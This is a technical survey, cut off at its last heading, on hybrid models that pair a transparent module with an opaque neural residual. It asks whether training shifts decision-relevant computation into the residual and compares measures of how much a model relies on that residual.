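# Does optimization push critical computation into the opaque residual of hybrid models?

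## Transparent models with a neural correction, and the question about them

A hybrid model combines two modules to make one prediction. The transparent module is one a person can read and check, such as a linear formula, a list of rules, a physical equation or a layer of named concepts. The residual module is an opaque neural network that corrects or supplements it. Researchers have built hybrids for credit scoring, image classification and the simulation of physical systems. This design makes most sense if the transparent module performs the important computations. But training rewards accurate predictions, and a hybrid can often predict just as accurately with an important computation in either module. The question is therefore which module performs such computations after training.

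Credit scoring gives the everyday case. Lenders have long estimated the risk of default with logistic regression, which is at bottom a weighted sum: so much for income, so much against for missed payments. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, keep the weighted sum and add the output of a neural network to it:

prediction = g(x) + r(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, g is the transparent module and r is the residual module. Both terms are in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), and a standard formula converts their sum into a probability. A loan officer can read the weights in g one at a time, but nobody can read r this way.

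Lenders have reasons to want both terms. A weighted sum is easy to audit, but unlike a neural network, it cannot represent a factor whose effect depends on another factor, such as a debt that is harmless at a high income and ruinous at a low one. The usual way to explain a network's prediction is to approximate the network afterwards with a simple model for cases close to the one in question. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) object that users typically don't know how accurate such an approximation is or how far it extends, so they cannot safely base a decision on it. Lenders also face legal requirements. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) list rules in Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana that require lenders to document the basis of automated credit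 decisions. A hybrid is meant to be nearly as accurate as a black box while leaving most of the prediction open to inspection.

### Corrections and routing

The added-correction design, g(x) + r(x), is common in physics and engineering, where g is a simulation based on known equations. Wang and Yu (2021), in *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems*, say the network in this design predicts the simulation's errors. Kanziga and colleagues use the same design for credit, but replace the neural network with a large collection of small decision trees, which is no easier to understand.

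In a routing design, a gate sends each case either to the transparent module or to the black box, and the chosen module makes the whole prediction. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that go to the transparent module. The rationale is that many cases are easy and don't need a complex model. In Schwartz and colleagues' version, a decision tree either answers or defers to the black box, so a person can always read why the tree deferred, but not why the black box answered as it did.

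### Concept bottleneck models and side channels

Another family of hybrids starts from the concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their two applications is grading arthritis from knee x-rays. Their model first predicts ten clinical concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. It then computes the grade from only those ten values, whereas an ordinary network would predict the grade directly from the pixels. Training therefore needs x-rays that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the grade.

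In the x-ray model, the network that finds the bone spur and the small network that turns the ten values into a grade both remain opaque. The layer between them, through which everything has to pass, is transparent and allows interventions. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that one value and watch the grade change.

The price is that the model can use only what its concepts convey. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that in practice people can rarely draw up a list of concepts that captures everything the task needs. Developers have therefore added a side channel, a residual module that carries extra information from the image to the final predictor:

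prediction = f(c, z)

with c the predicted concepts and z the signal in the side channel. Often z is a string of numbers with no assigned meaning. In one model that Debot and Marra analyse, z instead selects which of several learned logical rules to apply to the concepts. A person can read the rule but not the reason for selecting it, which is the reverse of the deferring tree. Any side channel also weakens interventions. Koh and colleagues noted that where the input has a second route to the answer, a user can no longer intervene on a single concept in isolation, since whatever the image says about bone spurs may still arrive the other way.

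Debot and Marra mention that other researchers often call the side channel a "residual", a word that can also cause confusion with residual networks, or ResNets. These are deep neural networks in which a block of layers adds its output to its own input, computing h + F(h). The path that carries h forward unchanged is a skip connection. The formula looks like g(x) + r(x), and Kanziga and colleagues cite ResNets as a precedent for fitting one model to another's errors. But Biparva, Schoukens and Materassi (2026), in *The Tutor-Pupil Augmentation*, explain that skip connections operate on hidden quantities inside the network and are meant to make deep networks easier to train, whereas in a hybrid the second model corrects the output of a main model that usually comes from prior knowledge. A skip connection does not divide a model into a part that people can check and a part that they cannot,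 because h is as unreadable as F(h).

### Joint and sequential training

A developer can fit the two parts of a hybrid in two ways. In sequential training, which Wang and Yu call two-stage training, the developer fits the transparent module alone, freezes it, computes its error on every training case and trains the residual module to predict those errors. Kanziga and colleagues do this with a scorecard. If the scorecard gives a borrower a 0.3 probability of default and the borrower defaults, the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and 0.7 becomes the target for the correction. They add the correction with the most weight where the scorecard's probability is near one half, because the prediction is least certain there.

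Joint training updates both parts at once to reduce the error of their combined prediction, as Medina-Olivares and colleagues do with their credit model. Each part can adapt to the other, which may help accuracy. Sequential training fits the transparent module first, so that it can capture whatever it is able to express before the neural part is trained. Routing designs involve a similar choice. According to Ferry and colleagues, a developer can train the black box first and then find the cases that a rule list could handle, or train the rule list first and specialise the black box in the remaining cases.

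Koh and colleagues use the term "sequential" differently. Their sequential concept bottleneck model trains the concept predictor first, then trains the label predictor on its outputs, with no residual module. Their "joint" model trains both predictors together on a weighted sum of the label error and the concept errors.

### The worry and the hope

Biparva and colleagues worry that models with an added correction lose their legibility where people have most reason to ask how they work. The transparent module supplies nearly the whole answer, in a form a person can follow, when it predicts well, but the network dominates when that module predicts badly. An auditor would therefore find a full explanation for an ordinary borrower but mostly r(x) for an unusual one. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case for side channels, in which the final predictor relies on the side channel alone, without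 using the named concepts. Kanziga and colleagues also raise a question of fairness, because the opaque share of a credit score differs between borrowers and might differ systematically with who they are.

On the hopeful view, the network handles only what the readable part leaves out. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) adopts this aim for physics, saying that the network should capture only information that the physical equations cannot, and that its effect should be as small as possible. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) proposes to enforce this aim by choosing a network that cannot imitate the physical model. With such a network, if the physical model is correct, the best-fitting hybrid has a correction of exactly zero.

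A network confined in this way might even be informative. Biparva and colleagues suggest using the corrections to see where the simple model fails, and they make the corrections easier to interpret by having the network adjust the simple model's inputs instead of its output. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats particles as points. If a network kept reducing the volume it fed into the law, a physicist could infer that particles take up room, add that to the equation, and need the network less. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) has the same aim, but uses an AI agent instead of a network to write readable formulas for what a linear model misses.

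### Computation that settles a decision

A score matters only through the decision it leads to, so the size of r(x) does not settle which of these views is right. Suppose a lender approves anyone who reaches 620 points. One applicant gets 612 points from the readable part and 15 from the network, and is approved at 627. Another gets 700 from the readable part, the network subtracts 40, and the applicant is still approved at 660. The network moved the second score much further, but it changed only the first decision.

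Computation is decision-relevant if removing it changes the decision, not just the score. For an added correction, the tester sets r(x) to zero and checks whether the score crosses the decision threshold. Medina-Olivares and colleagues report how often this happens as a disagreement rate. For a side channel, the tester replaces z with a value that does not depend on the input. For a routing model, the tester makes the transparent module answer the cases it would otherwise have handed off.

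Safety-relevant computation is decision-relevant computation in cases where a wrong decision causes serious harm, as when a model clears a patient who needs urgent treatment. Testing for it requires identifying the dangerous cases beforehand, using criteria independent of the model's scores, and then counting the changed decisions among those cases alone. An overall rate is not a substitute for that count because, if dangerous cases are rare, a network could determine the decision in every one of them and barely affect the overall rate.

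### Takeover, leftover work and leakage

If removing the network changes many decisions, that result is compatible with two quite different situations. A third problem can exist even without a residual module.

Takeover means that the residual module does work that the transparent module could have done. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein explain in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (2020) why this can happen in models that add a network to a linear formula. A flexible network can also represent a linear effect, so any portion of that effect can move from the formula to the network without changing any prediction. The accompanying software paper, *deepregression* (2021), gives a toy example in which the outcome is twice the input plus noise, and both the formula and the network receive the input. A model can fit the data with a slope of 2 in the formula and nothing in the network, or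 with a slope of 0.5 in the formula and the other 1.5 in the network. Both versions make the same predictions, but anyone who reads only the formula in the second will think the input's effect is a quarter of its true size.

Leftover work is the part of the task that the transparent module cannot do, whatever its parameters. Some of it comes from missing information, such as a sign of disease that is not on the list of concepts, and some comes from the module's form. Debot and Marra give the example of two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of them holds. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four combinations. A model with a linear final layer has to use its side channel for the rest.

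To tell takeover from leftover work, a tester also needs to refit the transparent module by itself. If removing the network changes a group of decisions and the refitted module restores them, the network had taken over work the module could do. If the refitted module still gets them wrong, the work was probably left over, though a poor refit will make takeover look like leftover work. A computer can fit a linear formula about as well as the data allow, but Ferry and colleagues point out that finding the best rule list or tree is often computationally intractable. Simulated data avoid this uncertainty because the experimenter knows the right formula and can check whether the refit recovers it.

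Leakage occurs inside the transparent module when predicted concept values carry information about the answer that the true concept values do not contain. For example, a bone spur may be either present or absent, but a model that passes on a score of 0.81 for one patient and 0.93 for another can encode extra information in the difference. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the final predictor comes to depend on the leaked information instead of the concepts, so explanations and interventions no longer mean what they appear to mean. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compares a concept model with an "oracle" that receives only the true concept value. If the concept model predicts the answer better than the oracle does, its concept values must contain more than the concept. Switching off a side channel would not expose this leakage, and a plain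 concept bottleneck model does not have one.

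## What theory says about which part learns what

A model with an added correction predicts g(x) + r(x), where g is the transparent module and r is the residual module, and training compares only this sum with the truth. If a developer adds some function d(x) to g and subtracts it from r, the new sum, (g + d) + (r − d), equals the old one, so every prediction stays the same. As long as both modules can represent their new functions, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) does not favor either version. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) uses this idea to define identifiability for models that add a network to a linear formula. The formula is identified only if no nonzero function can move between it and the network without changing the loss. If such a function exists, more data will not identify the formula, because both versions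 fit any data equally well.

How much can move depends on what both modules can represent. A linear formula, for instance, can take in or give up only linear effects. Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, work this out for a hospital X-ray machine whose controller adds a network to a physical model. They split the squared error on the training cases into two terms. In simplified notation, where P extracts from any list of values the part that the physical model could produce:

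loss = ‖Py − g − Pr‖² + ‖(y − Py) − (r − Pr)‖²

Here y lists the true outcomes, and g and r list the outputs of the physical model and the network. The first term covers the part of the outcomes that the physical model can fit. It depends only on the sum of g and r, so the loss is the same however the two modules divide that part between them. The second term does not contain g and covers the remainder, which only the network can fit. Takeover therefore happens entirely within the first term and does not reduce accuracy on the training data.

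The division of learning between the two parts can be even less constrained if the network receives the transparent module's output and can transform it freely. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) considers fixing the scientific parameters at different values and training the network as well as possible for each. If the network is flexible enough, the loss is about equally low for all of them. A model of a pendulum could have the wrong natural frequency and still predict the swing correctly, because the network compensates for the error.

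Some hybrids are much less exposed to this. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) studies models of chemical reactions in which networks learn the unknown parts of the equations. Adding a network to a fully specified model sometimes made remarkably little difference to whether the data could determine the model. The outcome depended on the number of networks, the constraints on them and the available data. For hybrids that generate data, *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had tried to stop the network from overpowering the physics, but that nobody had established in theory when the two parts are identifiable.

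Since moving computation between the modules doesn't change the predictions, a developer can move it back. Rügamer does this after training by fitting a linear formula to the network's output, adding the resulting weights to the transparent formula, and subtracting the same amount from the network. In the *deepregression* example, this would move the network's slope of 1.5 back into the formula and restore the formula's slope to 2. This repair is easy because the transparent module is linear, and a rule list has no equivalent shortcut. Other methods use a similar projection or a penalty on large corrections during training.

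### Training speed

If the loss does not settle the split, something else about training must. One candidate is how fast each module learns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Consider a hybrid in which both modules receive the same signal x and each has one adjustable weight:

f = w1·s1·x + w2·s2·x

The sensitivity of the transparent module, s1, is how strongly its output responds to a change in its weight, w1. The network has sensitivity s2 and weight w2. Both weights start at zero and have the same learning rate. Under squared error, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the corresponding sensitivity, so w1 and w2 grow in the ratio s1 : s2 at every step. Each part's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its sensitivity, so the contributions stay in the ratio s1² : s2² throughout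 training.

With s1 = 1 and s2 = 3, the ratio is 1:9, so the network learns 90% of the function. Suppose the true function is y = 2x, the mean of x² is 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step raises w1 by 0.02 and w2 by 0.06. This adds 0.02 and 0.18 to the slope, leaving 1.8 to learn. The second step adds 0.018 and 0.162. Training ends with a slope of 0.2 in the transparent module and 1.8 in the network, although the transparent module alone could have represented the whole slope.

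The network might have a sensitivity of 3 because its input is in different units or because it has more weights, rather than because it is more capable. Nine weights with a sensitivity of 1 each learn as fast together as one weight with a sensitivity of 3, because the speed of learning depends on the sum of the squared sensitivities.

The result also depends on settings that developers rarely choose with interpretability in mind. Giving the transparent module nine times the network's learning rate would produce an even split. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so here both weights would grow equally and the network would end with 75%. If the developer fits the transparent module first, no error remains in this example when joint training begins, so the network learns nothing.

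In this example, the usual penalty on large weights, the sum of their squares, favours the same split that gradient descent reaches without it, with 90% in the network. That solution has weights of 0.2 and 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4, while the solution that leaves everything in the transparent module has weights of 2 and 0 and a penalty of 4. This fits Takeishi's remark that standard penalties on the size of a network's weights are ineffective for recovering the scientific parameters.

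### The general formula

The same argument works for modules with many weights, provided that each module's output is linear in its weights. Let K1 be a table with a row and a column for every training case. Each entry measures how much a training step on one case changes the transparent module's prediction for another. K2 is the corresponding table for the network. At each moment, the output of module i changes at a rate of K_i times the current errors. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output of module i on the training cases:

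f_i = K_i (K1 + K2)^(−1) y

The formula assumes squared error, equal learning rates, very small steps, modules whose outputs start at zero, and training that continues until the combined model fits every training case. It also assumes that K1 and K2 stay constant, as they do for models that are linear in their weights.

The same formula appears in Gaussian process regression, which predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones. *Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling* (2024) shows that if the similarity measure is a sum of two measures, the prediction splits into two parts in this way. *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (2015) allows for noise in its derivation by adding a constant to the diagonal of K1 + K2, which leaves part of y unexplained by either module.

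The formula is easiest to understand one pattern at a time. If the outcomes contain a steady trend that the transparent module learns at speed 1 and the network at speed 9, the transparent module gets 1/(1 + 9) of the trend. If they also contain a U-shaped effect that the transparent module cannot represent, the module's speed for that effect is 0, and the network gets all of it, however slowly it learns. When both can represent a pattern, how much the network takes over depends on their relative speeds, and in this setting the takeover is usually partial.

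### Races between deeper paths

The assumption that K2 stays constant often fails in real networks. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) relies on the same linear approximation and notes that it describes extremely wide networks, whose internal features change very little during training. In other networks the features change, and the speed of learning changes with them.

A two-layer network contributes a product of two weights, u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so while both are small, both learn slowly. Suppose the network in the earlier example, y = 2x with a sensitivity of 3, computes 3·u·v·x, with u and v starting out equal. If the network's slope starts at a0, it ends at a0·e^(6w), where w is the final slope of the transparent module and the two final slopes add up to 2. Starting from a0 = 0.001, the network ends with a slope of 0.87 and the transparent module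 with 1.13. Starting from one millionth, the network ends with only 0.09. The transparent module has one layer, so it learns at full speed from the first step and fits most of the slope before the network's learning speeds up. An extra layer combined with a small start can therefore overturn the 90% result.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, describe learning in networks with several paths as a race to explain the data. In their analysis, a path learns faster if its input correlates strongly with the answer, and a set of weights learns faster if many paths share it. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. In these networks, a path used for all the data learns faster than one used for only a subset of the inputs or outputs. According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on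 Specialisation* (2025), one path computes the whole answer if it finishes learning before the other has begun, and the balance of the starting weights determines whether that happens.

A head start can have the same effect. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that when one of two paths was impaired for the first 150 passes through the data, the other path learned all the features. Whether later training undoes such a result seems to depend on the network. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums, eventually discard a poor early solution, while the ordinary nonlinear networks it tested did not.

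Most of this theory assumes infinitely small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger steps can spread the work across paths. With small steps, they also find that one path ends up doing all the work, and that it is the shallower one if the paths differ in depth. But a solution that concentrates the work in one path is sharp, meaning that a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Large steps repeatedly overshoot such a solution, and the resulting oscillations shift work to the other paths until the solution is flat enough for the step size. For H equally deep paths with L layers each, an even split multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L − 1), which is about 0.54 for two paths of 20 layers.

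Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear network with two paths, and in linear networks whose paths had different depths, from three to seven layers. In those linear networks, the shallow path kept the largest share of the work but lost some to the deeper one. None of these paths was a one-layer formula like a credit scorecard, so the result does not predict how a particular hybrid will divide its work. It does rule out the claim that training always concentrates work in whichever path learns fastest.

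### Experiments with competing branches

Most experiments on such competition use models that combine two modalities, such as images and text. Each modality has its own branch, and both branches are opaque, so these experiments can't show that training moves computation into a branch because it is opaque. They do test whether joint training leaves one branch unused.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise hand gestures, using one branch for colour video and another for depth video. When they cut the connections between the branches, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy and the depth branch lost 1%. Their explanation is that the model comes to rely on whichever input it learns from faster and then stops learning from the other.

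In another experiment, both branches received identical inputs. Many models still relied mostly on one branch, but neither branch had an advantage over repeated runs. This is a clear case of the loss favoring neither branch, since both had the same information.

Relying on the fast branch can reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of digit images, one coloured and one grey. The colour nearly determined the digit in the training data, but not in the validation data. A network that received only the grey images reached 99% accuracy, while one that received both reached 45%. Adjusting training to speed up learning in the neglected branch raised the second network's accuracy to 91%. In a separate test on images of 3D objects, stronger L1 regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, made the imbalance between branches worse.

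*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin et al., 2022) proves a related result for a simplified model that adds the outputs of two branches, as in g(x) + r(x). Each branch learns its input well when trained alone. When the two are trained jointly, the model classifies every training case correctly, but for each class only one branch learns the relevant feature, and the other stays close to its random starting point. The branch that learns is the one whose starting weights happen to match its feature better, after allowing for signal strength. Even a branch with a much weaker signal has some chance of being the one that learns. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) reports a similar effect in practice. On one dataset of sound and video, joint training underused the video, which was the more informative input.

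The type of loss contributes to this. Under squared error, as in the earlier example, both modules keep learning until no error remains. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which produces almost no gradient for a case once the model classifies it correctly with confidence. *Gradient Starvation* finds that if one feature is enough to classify the training cases, the gradients fade before the network learns a slower feature. In the paper's example, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clusters of points. It learned a curved boundary when no straight line could separate the clusters, but used only the points' horizontal position when the clusters were shifted slightly so that a straight line could. Longer training, several standard penalties and a different optimizer did not change this, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. The term "gradient starvation"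 comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses how the most common features slow the learning of the rarest.

In a hybrid, either part could starve the other. A network that learns fast could leave the formula with little to learn, but a formula that quickly separates the training cases could also leave the network learning little, even about unusual cases where its flexibility would have helped.

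Recent work suggests that the early stages of training matter most. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) examined three systems that detect anomalies in colour and depth images. In all three, joint training suppressed one input that worked well alone. Interfering with learning early in training did irreversible damage, and helping the suppressed input during that period prevented the imbalance. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) goes further by training each branch separately before joining them. For a hybrid, that would mean letting the transparent module learn before the network can compete with it.

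### Fitting the transparent module first

Sequential training gives the transparent module all the time it needs. If that module is a linear formula fitted by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, there is an exact guarantee. At the best weights, no small change in any weight can reduce the loss. This is possible only if the errors e are orthogonal to every linear function h of the inputs:

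Σ h(x)·e(x) = 0, summed over the training cases

If the network then learned only such a linear function h, the sum of squared errors would rise by Σ h(x)², so a purely linear correction never lowers the training error.

A small example shows this. Let the truth be y = 2x + x², with training cases at x = −1, 0 and 1, so that the outcomes are −1, 0 and 3. The best line is 2x + 2/3, and its errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. They add up to zero and have no slope. All that the network can usefully learn is the U shape. (A small network that can't represent the U shape exactly might include a bit of slope as a by-product, but the slope itself only adds to the loss.)

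The guarantee weakens if the first fit is incomplete. If a developer stops training the formula when its slope reaches 1.5 instead of 2, the network will learn the remaining error of 0.5x. Shrinkage, which pulls weights towards zero so that they depend less on noise, has the same effect. If the squares of x add up to 100 and the penalty is 25, a true slope of 2 is estimated as 200/125 = 1.6, which leaves 0.4x for the network to learn.

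The guarantee also requires the formula and the network to be trained on the same loss. A formula fitted to minimise absolute errors balances the number of errors on either side, regardless of their size, so a network that then learns from squared errors may find a linear trend in what is left. The guarantee doesn't cover every transparent module either. If a decision tree predicts the average outcome in each of its groups, its errors average zero within each group, but a tree with different groups might still reduce them. The network could then learn patterns that a better tree would have captured.

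New data can also undo the separation, because the errors were orthogonal only for the original cases. The function x² has no overall slope between −1 and 1, but it rises steeply between 0 and 2. If new applicants or measurements fall in that second range, the network's correction will behave much like a linear effect, and a refitted formula could capture much of it.

Even a perfect sequential fit does not guarantee that the formula is true. If the training cases had been x = 0, 1 and 2, with the same true relationship as before, the best line would have had a slope of 4, because it would have absorbed as much of the curved effect as possible. That may suit a lender who wants the readable part to account for most of the prediction, but not a physicist who needs the coefficient of 2. Takeishi proposes looking for the parameter value that leaves the network the simplest task, meaning that small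 changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, but acknowledges that this may not find the right value in every problem.

### Work that the transparent module cannot do

No order of training helps if the transparent module cannot represent the function. Debot and Marra's example, in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds, is exclusive-or. A linear readout gives each concept a weight, w1 and w2, adds a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. To be right when only one concept holds, it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, so w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. To be right when neither or both hold, it needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, so w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These requirements contradict each other, so no linear readout can get all four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, the best linear formula under squared error predicts 0.5 for all of them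 and so contributes nothing to the decision.

A side channel solves the problem by computing two signals, one for "the first concept but not the second" and one for the reverse, which the readout then adds. The side channel therefore performs the computation that determines every answer, even though the concepts already contained all the information. A person inspecting the readout would see a simple sum of two unnamed signals.

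Debot and Marra conclude from this that, in general, a model with a simple final predictor must rely more on its side channel than a model with an expressive one to reach the same accuracy on a complicated task. A developer who simplifies the readable part to make it easier to understand may therefore force more of the computation into the part that nobody can read.

The remedy here is to change the transparent module. Adding a third concept, "both hold", makes the task linear, because the answer is then the sum of the first two concepts minus twice the third. A small table of rules would also work. Neither fix is always available, because a task may depend on interactions that nobody thought to name. And a more expressive predictor makes it possible to do without the side channel, but does not stop the model from using it. When Debot and Marra trained models for accuracy alone, some of the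 models used the side channel even though the concepts were sufficient and the predictor was expressive enough. This is what we would expect if the loss does not distinguish between the two routes.

### When optimization is the cause

Optimization pushes work into the network if both modules could do the work, they train together, and the network learns it faster or has a head start. In the exclusive-or case, the cause is the developer's choice of a linear readout, because any training method that achieves high accuracy then has to use the side channel. Optimization also doesn't push work into the network when a shallow formula learns first and continues to do the work, or when the developer fits the formula fully before training the network.

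Developers can check which explanation applies to their own model by retraining it several times with different learning rates and starting weights for the two modules, keeping only versions that are about equally accurate. If the division of work changes a lot, training speed or chance determined it. If the network does the same work every time, it is more likely doing what the transparent module leaves over, and refitting the transparent module alone can confirm this.

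Under these mechanisms, which part learns a pattern depends on how strong and common the pattern is and whether the transparent module can express it. It doesn't depend directly on whether the computation settles a decision or keeps anyone safe. Important computations may still end up in the network more often than others if they tend to involve rare cases or interactions between factors, since a formula that fits the common cases well can easily miss both. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task.

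## Why a small correction can decide many outcomes

To find out whether the network performs the important computations in a hybrid, researchers need to measure how much the hybrid relies on it. They use several measures, which can give very different figures for the same model. The claim that a transparent module "does 95% of the work" therefore means little until the developer names the measure.

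### Four measures of reliance

The first measure is the share of the prediction's variance that comes from each module. If the two outputs are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the prediction. Otherwise the total also includes twice their covariance, which belongs to neither module. Suppose the formula computes 1.5x and the network computes −0.5x, where x has a variance of 1. The prediction is x, but the formula's variance is 2.25, or 225% of the total. This measure also ignores constants. If a network subtracts 10 points from every credit score, its output has no variance, yet a lender with a cutoff of 620 will reject everyone the formula scored from 620 to 629.

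The second is the share of output magnitude. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a version called concept contribution. Their language model passes its prediction through a layer of concepts, so that the score of each candidate token (a word or part of a word) is a sum of three terms. One comes from known concepts, which have human labels, one from "unknown" concepts, which the model discovers without labels, and one from the residual. Concept contribution is the following fraction, averaged over many predictions:

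(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Because unknown concepts count towards the numerator, a high concept contribution doesn't mean that a person could name the concepts responsible. The fraction is also calculated for one token at a time, whereas the model's output depends on how the scores of different tokens compare. If the concepts add 10 to the scores of two candidates, while the residual adds 0.5 to one and subtracts 0.5 from the other, concept contribution is 95% for both tokens, even though the residual alone determines which one scores higher.

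The third measure is how removing the residual module affects performance, for example how much accuracy falls. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build a ratio from such effects, called Concept Channel Importance. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The concepts' credit is the average of how much they help without the side channel and how much they help with it. The side channel's credit is calculated the same way, and the ratio is the concepts' share of the total. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping it above 0.5.

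A ratio of exactly 0.5 can describe two very different models, because each channel gets half the credit both when either could do the whole task alone and when neither is any use without the other. Removing the side channel does not reduce performance in the first case but destroys it in the second.

The fourth measure, agreement, is how often the model makes the same decision with and without the residual module. Debot and Marra define it for side channels as the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). They run the model once normally and once with a side-channel signal that doesn't depend on the input, and apply the decision threshold both times. SIS is the share of cases where the two decisions match, so a score of 100% means the side channel never changed a decision.

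Debot and Marra contrast SIS with an older measure, the completeness score, which estimates how much of the information needed for the task is already in the concepts. If the concepts contain all of that information, the score is perfect even when the final predictor ignores them and reads the answer from a single unnamed neuron in the side channel. In that case, nobody can follow how the model got from the concepts to the answer.

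Measuring agreement also reveals changes that accuracy misses. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined public test results for language models that developers had compressed to save memory. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Yet in half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Removing a residual module is different from compressing a model, but accuracy would still stay the same if equal numbers of answers changed in each direction, so a removal test that reports only accuracy could miss changes just as large.

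### Cases near the threshold

Suppose the transparent module supplies 95% of the prediction's variance and the network supplies 5%, and their outputs are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the decision threshold is at the median, removing the network changes about 7% of decisions. This follows because two normal scores with correlation ρ fall on opposite sides of their medians with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The correlation between the transparent module's output and the full prediction is √0.95, or about 0.975, which gives 7.2%.

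Now suppose the hybrid flags only the top 1% of cases. With the same threshold, the transparent module alone would fail to flag about 30% of them. (Lowering its threshold so that it also flags 1% of cases would reduce this to 24%.) Overall agreement is nevertheless higher than before, because almost all cases are far below the threshold on either score. One model thus gives five answers to the question of how much the transparent module does:

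| Measure | Transparent module |
|---|---|
| Share of variance | 95% |
| Share of magnitude, averaged over cases | 75% |
| Agreement with the threshold at the median | 93% |
| Agreement with the threshold at the top 1% | 99.5% |
| Flagged cases it would also flag alone | 70% |

For small corrections that are unrelated to how close a case is to the threshold, there is a simple approximation:

share of decisions changed ≈ density of cases at the threshold × average size of the correction

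If 0.5% of a lender's applicants sit at each score near the cutoff of 620, and the network moves scores by 10 points on average, it changes about 5% of decisions. It would change very few if hardly anyone scored near 620. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that when a language model is changed slightly, the number of answers that change depends on how many the original model chose by a narrow margin.

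The correction in Kanziga and colleagues' credit model has the most weight near a probability of one half. If the lender's cutoff is also near one half, the correction changes more decisions than you would expect from its average size.

Better predictions don't guarantee better decisions either. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested this with readers whose judgements added information to a model's predictions. It kept the model, readers and data the same and varied only the rewards for decisions, which moved the decision threshold. Under one set of rewards, the readers who improved the predictions most also tended to matter most for decisions, with an average correlation of 0.48. With the threshold at a probability of one sixth, the correlation was about zero. With a threshold far in the tail, measured decision value was zero in 18 of 25 comparisons, however much the reader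 had improved the predictions.

### Contributions that cancel

A small correction can also decide the outcome when the transparent module's contributions are large but nearly cancel. Suppose a model answers "yes" if its score is positive. The transparent module contributes +3.9 and −4.0, and the network contributes +0.3, so the total is +0.2 and the answer is "yes". Without the network, the total would be −0.1 and the answer would be "no", even though the network supplies less than 4% of the summed absolute contributions (0.3 of 8.2).

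That percentage depends on when the tester takes absolute values. If the tester adds up the transparent module's contributions first, they total only −0.1, and the network's share becomes 0.3 out of 0.4, or 75%. Concept contribution has the same ambiguity. The score would be 96% if the +3.9 came from known concepts and the −4.0 from unknown ones, but 25% if both came from known concepts.

*Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (Carli, Clement and colleagues, 2026) models how electric trucks and charging stations spread. Readable polynomial equations describe most of the process, and a neural network corrects them. The network's output was about 0.14 times the size of the equations' output, or roughly 12% of the total, so Carli and colleagues conclude that the network acts only as a local corrector.

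But they also explain that the simulation they were imitating contains if-then rules and hard limits, which smooth polynomials cannot reproduce, so the network has to do most of the modelling at those switching points. They list threshold government interventions among the things they left to the network. Someone using the model to learn what triggers an intervention would therefore learn little from the equations, even though the equations account for most of the output.

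### Rare cases and overall agreement

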